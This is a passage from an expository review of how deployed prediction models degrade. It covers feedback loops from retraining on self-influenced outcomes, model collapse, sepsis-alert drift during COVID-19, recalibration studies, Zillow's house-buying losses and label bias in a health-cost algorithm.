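The researchers set the cut-off so that the model always flagged 90% of the patients who died, and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it left unflagged. When doctors saved only 5% of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, specificity fell from 44% to 27% after one retraining, compared with a model that had no effect on care. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 60% with no effect on care, 48% when doctors saved 5% of these patients, and 41% when they saved half. Performance levelled off after two or three retrainings.

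Saving one patient in 20 does a lot of damage, yet saving ten times as many does only a little more. This may be because the simulation also assumed that neglect would kill 1% of the patients who the model correctly predicted would live.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model flags 90 of them and clears 540 of the 900 survivors. Saving 5% of the 90 removes about five deaths from the records, and the old cut-off still catches 89.5% of the rest. If neglect then adds about five deaths among patients the model had cleared, the old cut-off catches only 85%. To get back to 90%, the model has to flag many more people, most of whom will survive. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining damaged models even with little or no neglect, but the drop to 85% in this example includes the effect of neglect.

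Using one model can also make records less reliable for training another. In a second simulation, doctors used a model that predicts kidney injury, a condition that can lead to death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the records, 404 followed a kidney injury. Doctors in the simulation prevented 18 of these deaths when the kidney model was least effective, and 185 when they prevented half the injuries it correctly predicted. A new model trained to predict death then had a specificity of 58% in the first case and 54% in the second, compared with 63% on the original records.

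In the simulation, when doctors used both models at once, acting on one model's prediction could make the other's out of date. Of 23,053 predictions, 259 became out of date when doctors acted on 10% of correct warnings, and 12,803 did when they acted on 75%. This count treated a prediction as out of date once another had changed the patient's care, which is probably too strict, since many treatments have little effect on other risks.

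Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies. They gave the model an extra input showing whether doctors had acted on a prediction for the patient, but models relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients. They also left patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction out of the training data, which makes deaths even rarer in the records. The remedies helped somewhat but did not fully restore specificity, and both require a hospital to record which predictions its doctors acted on. The published version of the study, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports a 9–39% loss of specificity after one retraining and concludes that no single way of updating seems to work in every case.

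Neither team observed doctors using a model, so the size of the problem in real hospitals is unknown. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) warn that a hospital updating its model could remove the signals that made it useful. They call for methods that can distinguish a change in patients from the effect of the model.

### Recommendations and search rankings

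Recommendation systems affect their own data more directly, since people can easily choose the items a website shows them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users who each picked one new item per round. Ten new items arrived each round. The paper gives the length as 1,000 rounds in one place, but the schedules it describes add up to 100.

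Each user chose the item with the highest value of

n^(−0.8) × P

P is how much the user expects to enjoy the item, and n is its position in the list of recommendations. An item in second place counts 57% as much as it would in first place, and an item in tenth place counts 16% as much. The system has data only on which items people choose, not on P.

The researchers compared two training schedules. In one, they trained the system once after 50 rounds and ran it for another 50 without retraining. In the other, they trained it after ten rounds and again in every round that followed. They measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two people have each watched 50 videos and 20 are the same, the figure is 20/80, or 0.25. They compared this with the similarity under ideal recommendations, since people with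 similar tastes should choose some of the same items.

After a single training, users' choices became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, their choices grew more and more alike without a matching gain in how much they enjoyed the items. This happened when the system recommended popular items, matched items to a user's tastes, followed a user's friends, or found patterns in everyone's past choices, but not when it recommended items at random. The users whose enjoyment fell furthest short of the ideal tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

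Chaney and colleagues assumed that users already know, on average, 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it, which leaves little room for recommendations to help. Real visitors to a video site know much less, so recommendations can help them more. The study is therefore better evidence that repeated training makes choices converge than that it makes people worse off. In a preliminary test, weighting past choices to account for the influence of recommendations made users' choices less similar and increased their enjoyment.

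Chaney and colleagues had to assume the effect of position, but it can also be measured. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measures it for online search, using a browser extension that rearranged results at random while people searched as usual, imitating changes to a search engine's algorithm. Normally the top result gets more clicks partly because it is better. With random rearrangement, any systematic difference in clicks comes from the arrangement. The analysis covers tens of thousands of clicks.

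The experiment was designed to measure a search engine's "performative power", meaning its ability to steer web traffic by rearranging results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove that this power is at least as large as the effect of position on clicks. Suppose 40% of people click on a site when it comes first and 25% when it comes second. By swapping the two results, the search engine can change whether at least 15% of people click on the site, and it may be able to influence more by other means, such as moving the site to the second page. The proof assumes that small changes to the engine's scores are enough to swap neighbouring results, and that one person's clicks don't affect another's. The experiment measured only how ranking affects clicks. It didn't retrain a search engine on those clicks, so it can't show whether an early advantage grows.

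Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a theoretical reason why it might fade instead. In the simplest version, the time people spend watching a video is

watch time = α × quality + β × predicted watch time

As in the earlier video example, the site promotes videos that it expects people to watch. Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, so that promotion counts for far more than quality. Video A has a quality of 10 minutes and video B has a quality of 20, but the site starts by predicting 30 minutes for A and 10 for B. After one retraining, the predictions are 28 and 11. After 11 retrainings, the site predicts more time for B than for A. The predictions eventually approach 10 and 20, because quality contributes the same amount at each retraining while the effect of the first prediction shrinks by a tenth.

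If β is greater than 1, the predictions grow without limit, as the lender's did with a coefficient of 1.5. Hardt shows that the site can prevent this by penalizing large predictions in the loss. With a strong enough penalty, the predictions settle at values that are too low but still rank B above A, which is enough for ranking videos but not for setting interest rates. Hardt also calculates β from three successive versions of the model, much as the lender could estimate its coefficient from past versions.

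The result seems to conflict with the simulation by Chaney and colleagues because the two rest on different assumptions. In Hardt's model, every video keeps appearing in the data, there is enough data to remove random error, and the site can make a separate estimate for each video. In the simulation, people choose one item from a long list, and the system gets no data on how much they would have enjoyed the rest.

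### Training on a model's own output

People now publish a great deal of text written by language models, and some of it ends up in the training data of later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that repeated training on such output can make rare content disappear.

Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 sentences, one of which mentions a rare side effect of a drug. If the model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, each sentence it writes has a 0.1% chance of mentioning the side effect. The developers then generate 1,000 new sentences and train the next model on those alone. There is a 37% chance that none of the new sentences mentions the side effect, in which case neither the next model nor any later one trained this way will mention it.

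If the side effect survives, it may appear once or several times, and it could still vanish in the next generation. The chance that it has vanished is 73% by the fifth generation and 84% by the tenth. Its average frequency over many runs is still 0.1%, because it becomes more common in a few of them. A fact that began in 100 of the 1,000 sentences would almost certainly survive ten generations. Real models are less exact, because they give some probability to sentences they have never seen and add errors of their own.

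Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that model collapse depends on discarding the original data. When they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the error stayed within a limit instead of continuing to grow.

The same example shows why. If the makers keep the first 1,000 sentences and add 1,000 generated ones in every round, the original mention of the side effect never disappears, and each new batch is a smaller share of the total: half, then a third, then a quarter. The variance of the side effect's frequency grows with every round when each batch replaces the last, but keeping everything limits it to about two thirds of the variance that a single round of replacement causes.

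Keeping old data stops the model from drifting further, but it does not correct an error that was there at the start. For that, the makers need new data from the real world. Hardt considers a model that learns from a mixture in which a share λ comes from the previous model and the rest is fresh. With unlimited data,

error after the next round = λ × current error

If 10% of the data is fresh each round, λ is 0.9 and the error halves in about seven rounds. If none is fresh, λ is 1 and the error never changes. This also shows that the side effect in the example vanished because the samples were small, since with unlimited data a perfectly fitted model could train on its own output forever without losing anything.

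The error can still approach zero if the share of fresh data shrinks over time, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. The error approaches zero if the share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, but never falls below half its original size if the share is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on.

Keeping all the old output protects a model from random drift, but here it also makes the model slow to improve. If the makers discard nothing and each round adds one part fresh text for every nine parts generated text, then in the long run halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as they have already completed.

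As of 2026, researchers mainly disagree about which of these cases resembles real practice. Hardt writes that developers rarely discard data, which makes total model collapse look unlikely. But his proofs assume that the fresh data come from the stable source, and developers who collect new text from the web often can't tell which parts a model wrote. Models may still lose rare knowledge if it appears in too few places for a limited sample to include it.

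Feedback loops could also involve people's beliefs. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and colleagues suggest that language models learn beliefs from what people write, repeat them to users, and learn them again from what those users write next. Beliefs would then become less diverse, and false ones could become hard to correct. The researchers simulated this process using language models in place of people. In real conversations with GPT models, they also found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of what users wrote after OpenAI released new versions.

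That pattern fits the hypothesis, but conversations could also become less varied because a new version attracts different users or because the same users use it for different tasks. Less varied messages also don't prove that anyone's beliefs have changed. The simulation has a weakness similar to that of the Oakland simulation, because its result depends on how readily the simulated people adopt a model's opinions. A stronger test would give randomly chosen people different models for several months and ask about their beliefs before and after. That would cover only half the loop unless the researchers also trained a new model on what those people wrote.

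### Why some loops settle and others run away

The same update rule can lead to either result. Take the intensive-care example again, but let doctors trust only a share γ of the model's false alarms. If the hospital sets the cut-off from the latest records alone, then

next false-alarm rate = 0.2 + 0.8 × γ × current rate

When doctors trust every false alarm, the model's false alarm rate climbs towards 100%. It settles at 71% when they trust 90% of false alarms, and at 33% when they trust half. Doctors who sometimes overrule the model add information that it didn't produce, which limits how far its errors can spread. Even 33% is much higher than the 20% that the hospital's records would show.

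A feedback loop can also stabilize because the model's influence stays the same from round to round. In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, the model changed the outcomes of a fixed share of patients in each period, and performance levelled off. Influence that grows with every round, as in the urn model, is more dangerous.

Hardt's result allows for much stronger influence, but only if the outcomes still contain something the model can't change and every kind of case stays in the data. The lender that refuses loans to a whole district fails the second condition because it gets no new outcomes from there. The makers of the language model also fail it once no sentence in their data mentions the drug's side effect.

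## Deployed models after the world around them changed

Hospitals provide much of the evidence on how deployed models age, because many hospitals store each prediction along with what later happened to the patient. When a hospital's model predicts poorly, the patients may have changed, staff may have started recording patient information differently, or the model may have been poor from the start.

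### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs fast treatment. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the health-records company Epic Systems, scores each hospital patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported that they were getting too many.

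*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the patients the model flagged each day across four health systems.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
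| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. That alone would raise the percentage of patients with an alert, but it explains only part of the rise to 21%. If all 953 flagged patients had stayed and only unflagged ones had left, 14% of patients would have had an alert three weeks after the first case. The rest of the rise comes from 410 extra alerts a day, which the departure of healthier patients can't explain, so the model must have rated the remaining patients as sicker.

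Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the Michigan alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". That would be concept shift, since a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often came from a virus. One of them chaired the committee that switched the model off, so they were well placed to know its reasons, but their letter gives no accuracy figures. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy either, and write only that shift could have caused the increase in alerts. They also point out that more than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so patients may really have been sicker.

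To settle the question, a hospital would have to compare sepsis rates among patients with the same score before and during the pandemic. If the rate fell, the relation between score and sepsis had changed. If it stayed the same, the alerts correctly reflected a sicker group of patients. The alert counts are good evidence that the mix of patients shifted, but they don't show that the model became less accurate.

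Epic's sepsis model was not very accurate even before the COVID-19 pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the same Michigan hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. A hospital that first checked the model in 2020 and compared the result with Epic's figures could easily have blamed the pandemic for poor accuracy that predated it.

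Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was labeled. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, one of the researchers says Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order adds little.

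Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old version ran silently alongside it, so both scored the same patients in the same months. The new version had an AUC of 0.82–0.92, compared with 0.65–0.84 for the old. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the old.

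This comparison is much better than most, but it can't show what caused the improvement, because Epic had added local tuning, changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its design. The new alerts may also have led staff to order more cultures and antibiotics, which the researchers used to identify sepsis. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the switch, so this effect was probably small. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a threshold copied from another hospital could have worked badly. In August 2025, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the old version.

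### Ranking and calibration

A model can keep ranking patients correctly by risk even as its probabilities become inaccurate, as the LendingClub models did with borrowers. Suppose a model divides 200 surgical patients into two equal groups and correctly estimates a 10% risk of death for one and 30% for the other. The table gives deaths per 100 patients after each of two different improvements in care.

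| Group | Estimated risk | Deaths at first | After better care for everyone | After a treatment that helps only high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 10% | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| High risk | 30% | 30 | 15 | 10 |

Either improvement halves the total number of deaths, so the average estimate is twice as high as it should be. After better care for everyone, the AUC barely changes (from 0.66 to 0.64), and the hospital can correct the model by halving its estimates. After the targeted treatment, the AUC is 0.50, no better than guessing. Halving the estimates gives 5% and 15%, which are wrong for both groups.

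Hospitals usually recalibrate on the logit scale that Google used for flu:

logit(new estimate) = a + b × logit(old estimate)

Changing a moves all the estimates up or down, and changing b spreads them out or squeezes them together. As long as b is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so recalibration can't restore lost ranking ability. But recalibration takes far fewer new cases than fitting a whole model, because the hospital has to estimate only one or two numbers.

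Most of the best-documented drift is of this repairable kind. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, performed in 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

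These figures are stronger evidence of concept shift than the sepsis alerts. The predicted death rate rose by about a third because patients were older and had more recorded risk factors. If the relation between risk factors and death had stayed the same, the actual rate should have risen too, but it fell by about a third. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare probably explain the fall. Hospitals may also have begun recording risk factors more thoroughly, which would raise the predictions even if the patients had not changed. Judged by the model, a hospital that lost 4% of its patients in 2011 would have seemed to do far better than expected, when it was doing worse than average.

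Van Calster and colleagues report a similar pattern for models of kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals. Researchers fitted several types of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, to patients admitted in 2003 and tracked the models' performance to 2012. The AUC stayed at about 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

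A stable AUC can hide other problems when the outcome is rare. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (2023) tested models that predict death after surgery, which happens to about 1% of patients. The AUC of some models hardly changed during the pandemic, but the trade-off between correctly predicting deaths and raising false alarms got much worse.

AUC can fall even when the relation between predictors and outcome hasn't changed, because patients who are more alike are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 heart-disease models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 on the original data to 0.64 on new patients. Adjusting for differences between the two sets of patients raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the new patients being more alike.

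### When the codes change

On 1 October 2015, American health care replaced the ICD-9 diagnosis codes with the more detailed ICD-10. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (2020) examined insurance records covering about 22 million people a month and found that 99.8% of diagnoses used the new codes in the first month. The average age of the people in the data and their mix of sexes and insurance types hardly changed, so if a disease suddenly became more or less common in the records that October, the change of codes is by far the most likely reason.

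*Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (2023) tested how the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes affected a neural network trained only on patients from before 2014 to predict heart failure and stroke. Its AUC declined gradually at first, then dropped quickly between October and December 2015. The test used old records rather than a live system, but the timing of the sharp drop makes the code change a fairly convincing cause. A model that relies on 428.0, a common ICD-9 code for heart failure, loses that input once doctors enter I50.9 instead.

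Hospitals can translate old codes into new ones, though some have no exact match. The damage also depends on which diagnoses a model uses. *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* (2019) found that the switch made little difference to seven of eight groups of mental health diagnoses in ten health systems. The eighth group, psychotic disorders other than schizophrenia and schizoaffective disorder, appeared to become less common. The researchers traced this to the software doctors use to look up diagnoses, because its search terms now led to different codes. A model that used the psychosis codes would have received data showing a fall in illness that probably never happened.

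A model can also perform worse when it first goes live because the live system handles data differently. Ötles, Oh and Li (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, followed a Michigan model that predicts which patients will catch an infection in hospital. It had an AUC of 0.778 on records from 2019–20 and did only slightly worse in live use in 2020–21, the first full year of the pandemic. They attribute most of the gap to differences in how the live system obtained and processed the data, and little of it to changes in patients or care. The hospital could therefore have recovered much of the loss by fixing its data feed, without retraining the model.

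### Models that held up

Davis and colleagues checked two models in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. One predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Canadian researchers developed it on patients in Ontario, and Vanderbilt recalibrated it for its own patients. From January 2018, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions fluctuated for two and a half years without a significant trend, although it may have declined in the final year, to March 2022. Vanderbilt used the model to compare quality of care, not to choose treatments, so its predictions were unlikely to affect outcomes. The count missed patients who returned to a different hospital.

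The other model flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. In its first year, staff had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have either. In February 2021, just after the hospital began using the model on a much broader group of patients, the number rose to 136. Suicidal behaviour was presumably rarer in the broader group, and among the kind of patients the model had covered before, the number was 22. Field reports rarely have such a comparison group, and without it the hospital might have retrained a model that was still working.

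Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on records up to 2021. None of the AUCs changed significantly, even during the pandemic, and the researchers report no surge in alerts. There was no sudden surge, but at the community hospital the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. Staff there would have had to deal with about 45% more alerts for the same amount of sepsis. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to longer patient records, which gave the model more observations that could trigger an alert. At the other hospital, a specialist heart and diabetes centre, the alert rate stayed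 at about 13%.

### What updating achieved

These studies suggest that models need updating every few years, but that no single interval suits them all. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of a model for kidney injury after a heart procedure. Researchers monitored the model's calibration for six years and updated the model only when its calibration worsened, which took one retraining and two recalibrations. The updated model was better calibrated than both the original and a version they retrained every year.

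Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.7 million operations at American veterans' hospitals. They fitted three models, for deaths, pneumonia and readmissions, to operations from 2013, then ran them on the following ten years of records with an automatic check on calibration. The check led them to recalibrate the deaths model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmissions model six times. Several of these recalibrations fell in 2020.

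Recalibration kept the predicted probabilities of death and pneumonia close to the actual rates but did not restore the accuracy of either model's yes-or-no predictions. For readmissions, it restored both the probabilities and the accuracy of the yes-or-no predictions. However, the original model had been catching a growing share of readmissions, and the updated model caught a smaller share than the original had in 2013. This is probably because readmissions had become rarer, so recalibration lowered the model's estimates. Lower estimates put fewer patients above the cut-off, which reduces false alarms but increases missed cases.

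An update can also help some patients more than others. The pneumonia model's calibration got worse over time for men but not for women, so the gap between them narrowed. Recalibration then helped men more, and in later years the gap was wider than it would have been without the update. Men made up 91% of the cases, so an update's average effect mostly reflects its effect on men. Updating also failed to close an accuracy gap that had opened between Black and white patients in the same model.

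When a model still ranks cases as well as it used to, recalibrating it can bring most of the improvement that a complete refit would. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (2017) compares recalibration and refitting on a model that sorts uncertain early pregnancies into normal, failing and ectopic ones. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between estimate and outcome, where lower is better. On later patients, the old model scored 0.172. Recalibration lowered this to 0.158 and refitting to 0.157. Adding a new input, the hormone progesterone, lowered it further, to 0.150.

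Refitting can also do harm. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) started with a model that predicted death within a year of a lung transplant. It was fitted to patients from 2007–09, and they updated it every three months from 2010 to 2015.

| Update every three months | Numbers estimated | AUC | Brier score | Calibration slope |
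|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.603 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Adjust a only | 1 | 0.605 | 0.113 | 0.76 |
| Refit to the latest three months | 15 | 0.570 | 0.118 | 0.02 |
| Refit to the latest two years | 15 | 0.602 | 0.113 | 0.76 |

The calibration slope is the value of b that would best correct the estimates, and the ideal is 1. A slope of 0.02 means that the differences between patients' estimated risks were almost pure noise. An average quarter had only about 60 deaths from which to estimate 15 numbers. With two years of data, the refitted model did about as well as the recalibrated one. In this trade-off between random error and outdated data, random error was the bigger danger.

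The study probably overstates how well frequent updating would work in practice. Each update used the one-year survival of patients from one quarter, and the researchers tested the updated model on patients from the next quarter. A hospital would have to wait a year for those outcomes before it could update the model.

*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023) found that updating a model of death from COVID-19 could make it worse. At the second of three checks, a refitted version had a C-index (a version of the AUC for survival times) of 0.91, while the original had 0.94. At the first check, a method that blends old estimates with new data had a C-index of 0.76. A hospital should therefore test each update against its current model, on patients whose data were not used to fit either version.

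### Zillow's house-buying programme

Businesses publish much less about their models than hospitals do, but the losses at Zillow, an American property website, were too large to hide. Zillow bought houses at prices based partly on its own forecasts, repaired them and resold them a few months later. On 2 November 2021 it announced it would close the programme. It had cut the recorded value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back, and it expected to lose another $240–265 million in the following quarter. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated".

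Barton blamed forecasting. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow had also changed its pricing to make higher offers so that it could buy more houses. If so, part of the overpayment resulted from a business decision. Opendoor, a rival that bought houses in much the same way, had no write-down on that scale in the same quarter, which also suggests that the market was not the whole problem.

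A company can overpay even when its forecasts are right on average. Suppose two houses are each worth $400,000, and the company's model values one at $380,000 and the other at $420,000. If the owners know what their houses are worth, only the second owner sells, and the company overpays by $20,000 on the one house it buys. This would happen even in a steady market, and buying faster would multiply the loss.

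The $304 million therefore includes the cost of forecast errors, deliberately higher offers and owners' choices, and the public figures don't separate them. To work out the model's share, Zillow would have to compare the forecasts before any staff adjustments with the final sale prices of all the houses it made offers on, including those it failed to buy. The evidence isn't enough to attribute the episode to distribution shift.

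### What field reports leave out

COVID-19 affected every hospital in the spring of 2020, so none of these studies has a true control group. Researchers can partly make up for this by measuring how fast a model was already deteriorating before the pandemic. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) does this for a risk model used across American veterans' hospitals, measuring drift separately for the years before the pandemic and for its beginning. If a model was already losing a percentage point of accuracy a year, only a loss beyond that is evidence that the pandemic made it worse. Even the extra loss could come from changes in the patients, their treatments or how hospitals recorded either.

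The published cases are also not a fair sample, because researchers write up failures more readily than successes. Ötles and colleagues note that few researchers report how their models perform in live use. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) says that hospitals have long relied on user complaints to learn that a model needs attention. Complaints are more likely to reveal faults that annoy people than missed alerts, which nobody complains about. Michigan's nurses noticed the extra sepsis alerts within weeks, but it took a formal study to show that the same model was missing two thirds of sepsis cases.

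*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) points out that treatment prompted by a model's predictions can distort even complete records. The heart-surgery figures may be an example. If surgeons took extra care with patients whom EuroSCORE rated as high-risk, the score contributed to the fall in deaths between 2001 and 2011, but the records would look the same as if surgery had simply improved.

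## Audits of models trained on flawed records

EuroSCORE went out of date, but its training records were reliable because hospitals rarely make mistakes in recording whether a patient died. Other models are trained on records that were wrong from the start. Retraining these models on newer records doesn't help, because those records contain the same mistake.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a health insurer wants to estimate how much care its patients need, but it has records only of how much they received. Two equally large groups need 10 units of care each on average. The first group's records average 10. People in the second group live further from a clinic and see doctors less often, so their records average 7. A model fitted by squared error tends towards the average record for each kind of case, just as the lender's model reproduced the 12% default rate:

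estimate = true average + average error in the records

Random errors are too high about as often as they are too low, so they mostly cancel in an average. If single records are off by about 4 units at random, the average of 100 records is off by about 0.4 and the average of 10,000 by about 0.04. The second group's shortfall of 3 units is systematic, so it stays at 3 however many records the insurer collects, and more data only makes the insurer more confident in the wrong figure.

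As with the lender's false entries, the wrong estimate scores better on held-out records. On the second group's held-out records, an estimate of 7 has an average squared error of 16, compared with 25 for the correct estimate of 10.

The insurer could remove each patient's group from the model's inputs. If no other input revealed the group, the model would estimate 8.5 for everyone, which is too low on average but treats the groups alike. In practice, a patient's address or past spending usually reveals the group, and the estimates return to 10 and 7.

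Random errors in yes-or-no labels don't fully cancel out. Suppose 20% of cases are truly "yes" and a clerk flips one label in ten at random. The records then show 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. An analyst who knows the clerk's error rate can work back to 20%, and the errors don't change how cases rank by their likelihood of being "yes". According to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a model can still learn unbiased estimates if both labels are wrong equally often, but not by simply maximising accuracy if one label is wrong more often than the other. Fairness suffers most when the error rate differs between groups of people, because the ranking is then wrong too.

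Inputs can also be flawed, and may need the opposite remedy. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examines a model that uses family history of disease, which is recorded less accurately for Black participants. A model that ignored race underestimated their risk. When the researchers added race as an input, Black participants made up 74.4% of the half rated most at risk, up from 66.1%. Adding race works when the recorded outcomes are sound, because the model can learn from them how much to correct. The insurer's outcomes are flawed, so telling its model each patient's group would only help it learn those flaws.

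### A health algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found much the same problem in real use. American hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for their programmes of extra nursing and appointments for people with complex illnesses. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The audited algorithm came from Optum, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*.

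Auditors of commercial software usually see only its inputs and outputs. Obermeyer and colleagues also knew which label the algorithm predicted, and they could link each score to the patient's later medical records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

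The algorithm didn't use race, but at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and other measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

To measure how this affected who was selected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients near the threshold were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

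The cause was the label, which was a patient's cost in the following year. The algorithm's predictions of that cost were nearly unbiased. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who compared predictions with costs would have passed it. Black patients cost more on average because they were sicker overall, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, they cost $1,801 less a year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to strained relations between Black patients and doctors. Those explanations come from other studies, and the audit doesn't separate their effects.

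The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on different labels and compared the 3% of patients that each rated highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

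Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7%, with only a modest loss in predicting cost. That was still far below the simulation's 46.5%, but the simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't available to a model in advance, so 26.7% is the better guide to what a hospital could have achieved.

Doctors could override the scores, but they barely changed the programme's racial makeup. Of the patients who entered, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues interpreted this as doctors correcting a small part of the bias, but their own test showed that the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83).

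The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This confirmation is unusually strong because the company had no obvious reason to want it. But the analysis used stored records, so it doesn't show that more Black patients got help or that the help improved their health.

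The better label also has a weakness, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. People who seldom see a doctor will therefore look healthier than they are. The blood pressure and blood sugar measurements are a partial check, but they too cover only patients who had the tests.

### Past hiring decisions

An employer can't know how the people it rejected would have performed, which is the selective-labels problem again. Many employers therefore train models on earlier hiring decisions and use "hired" as a proxy label for "good".

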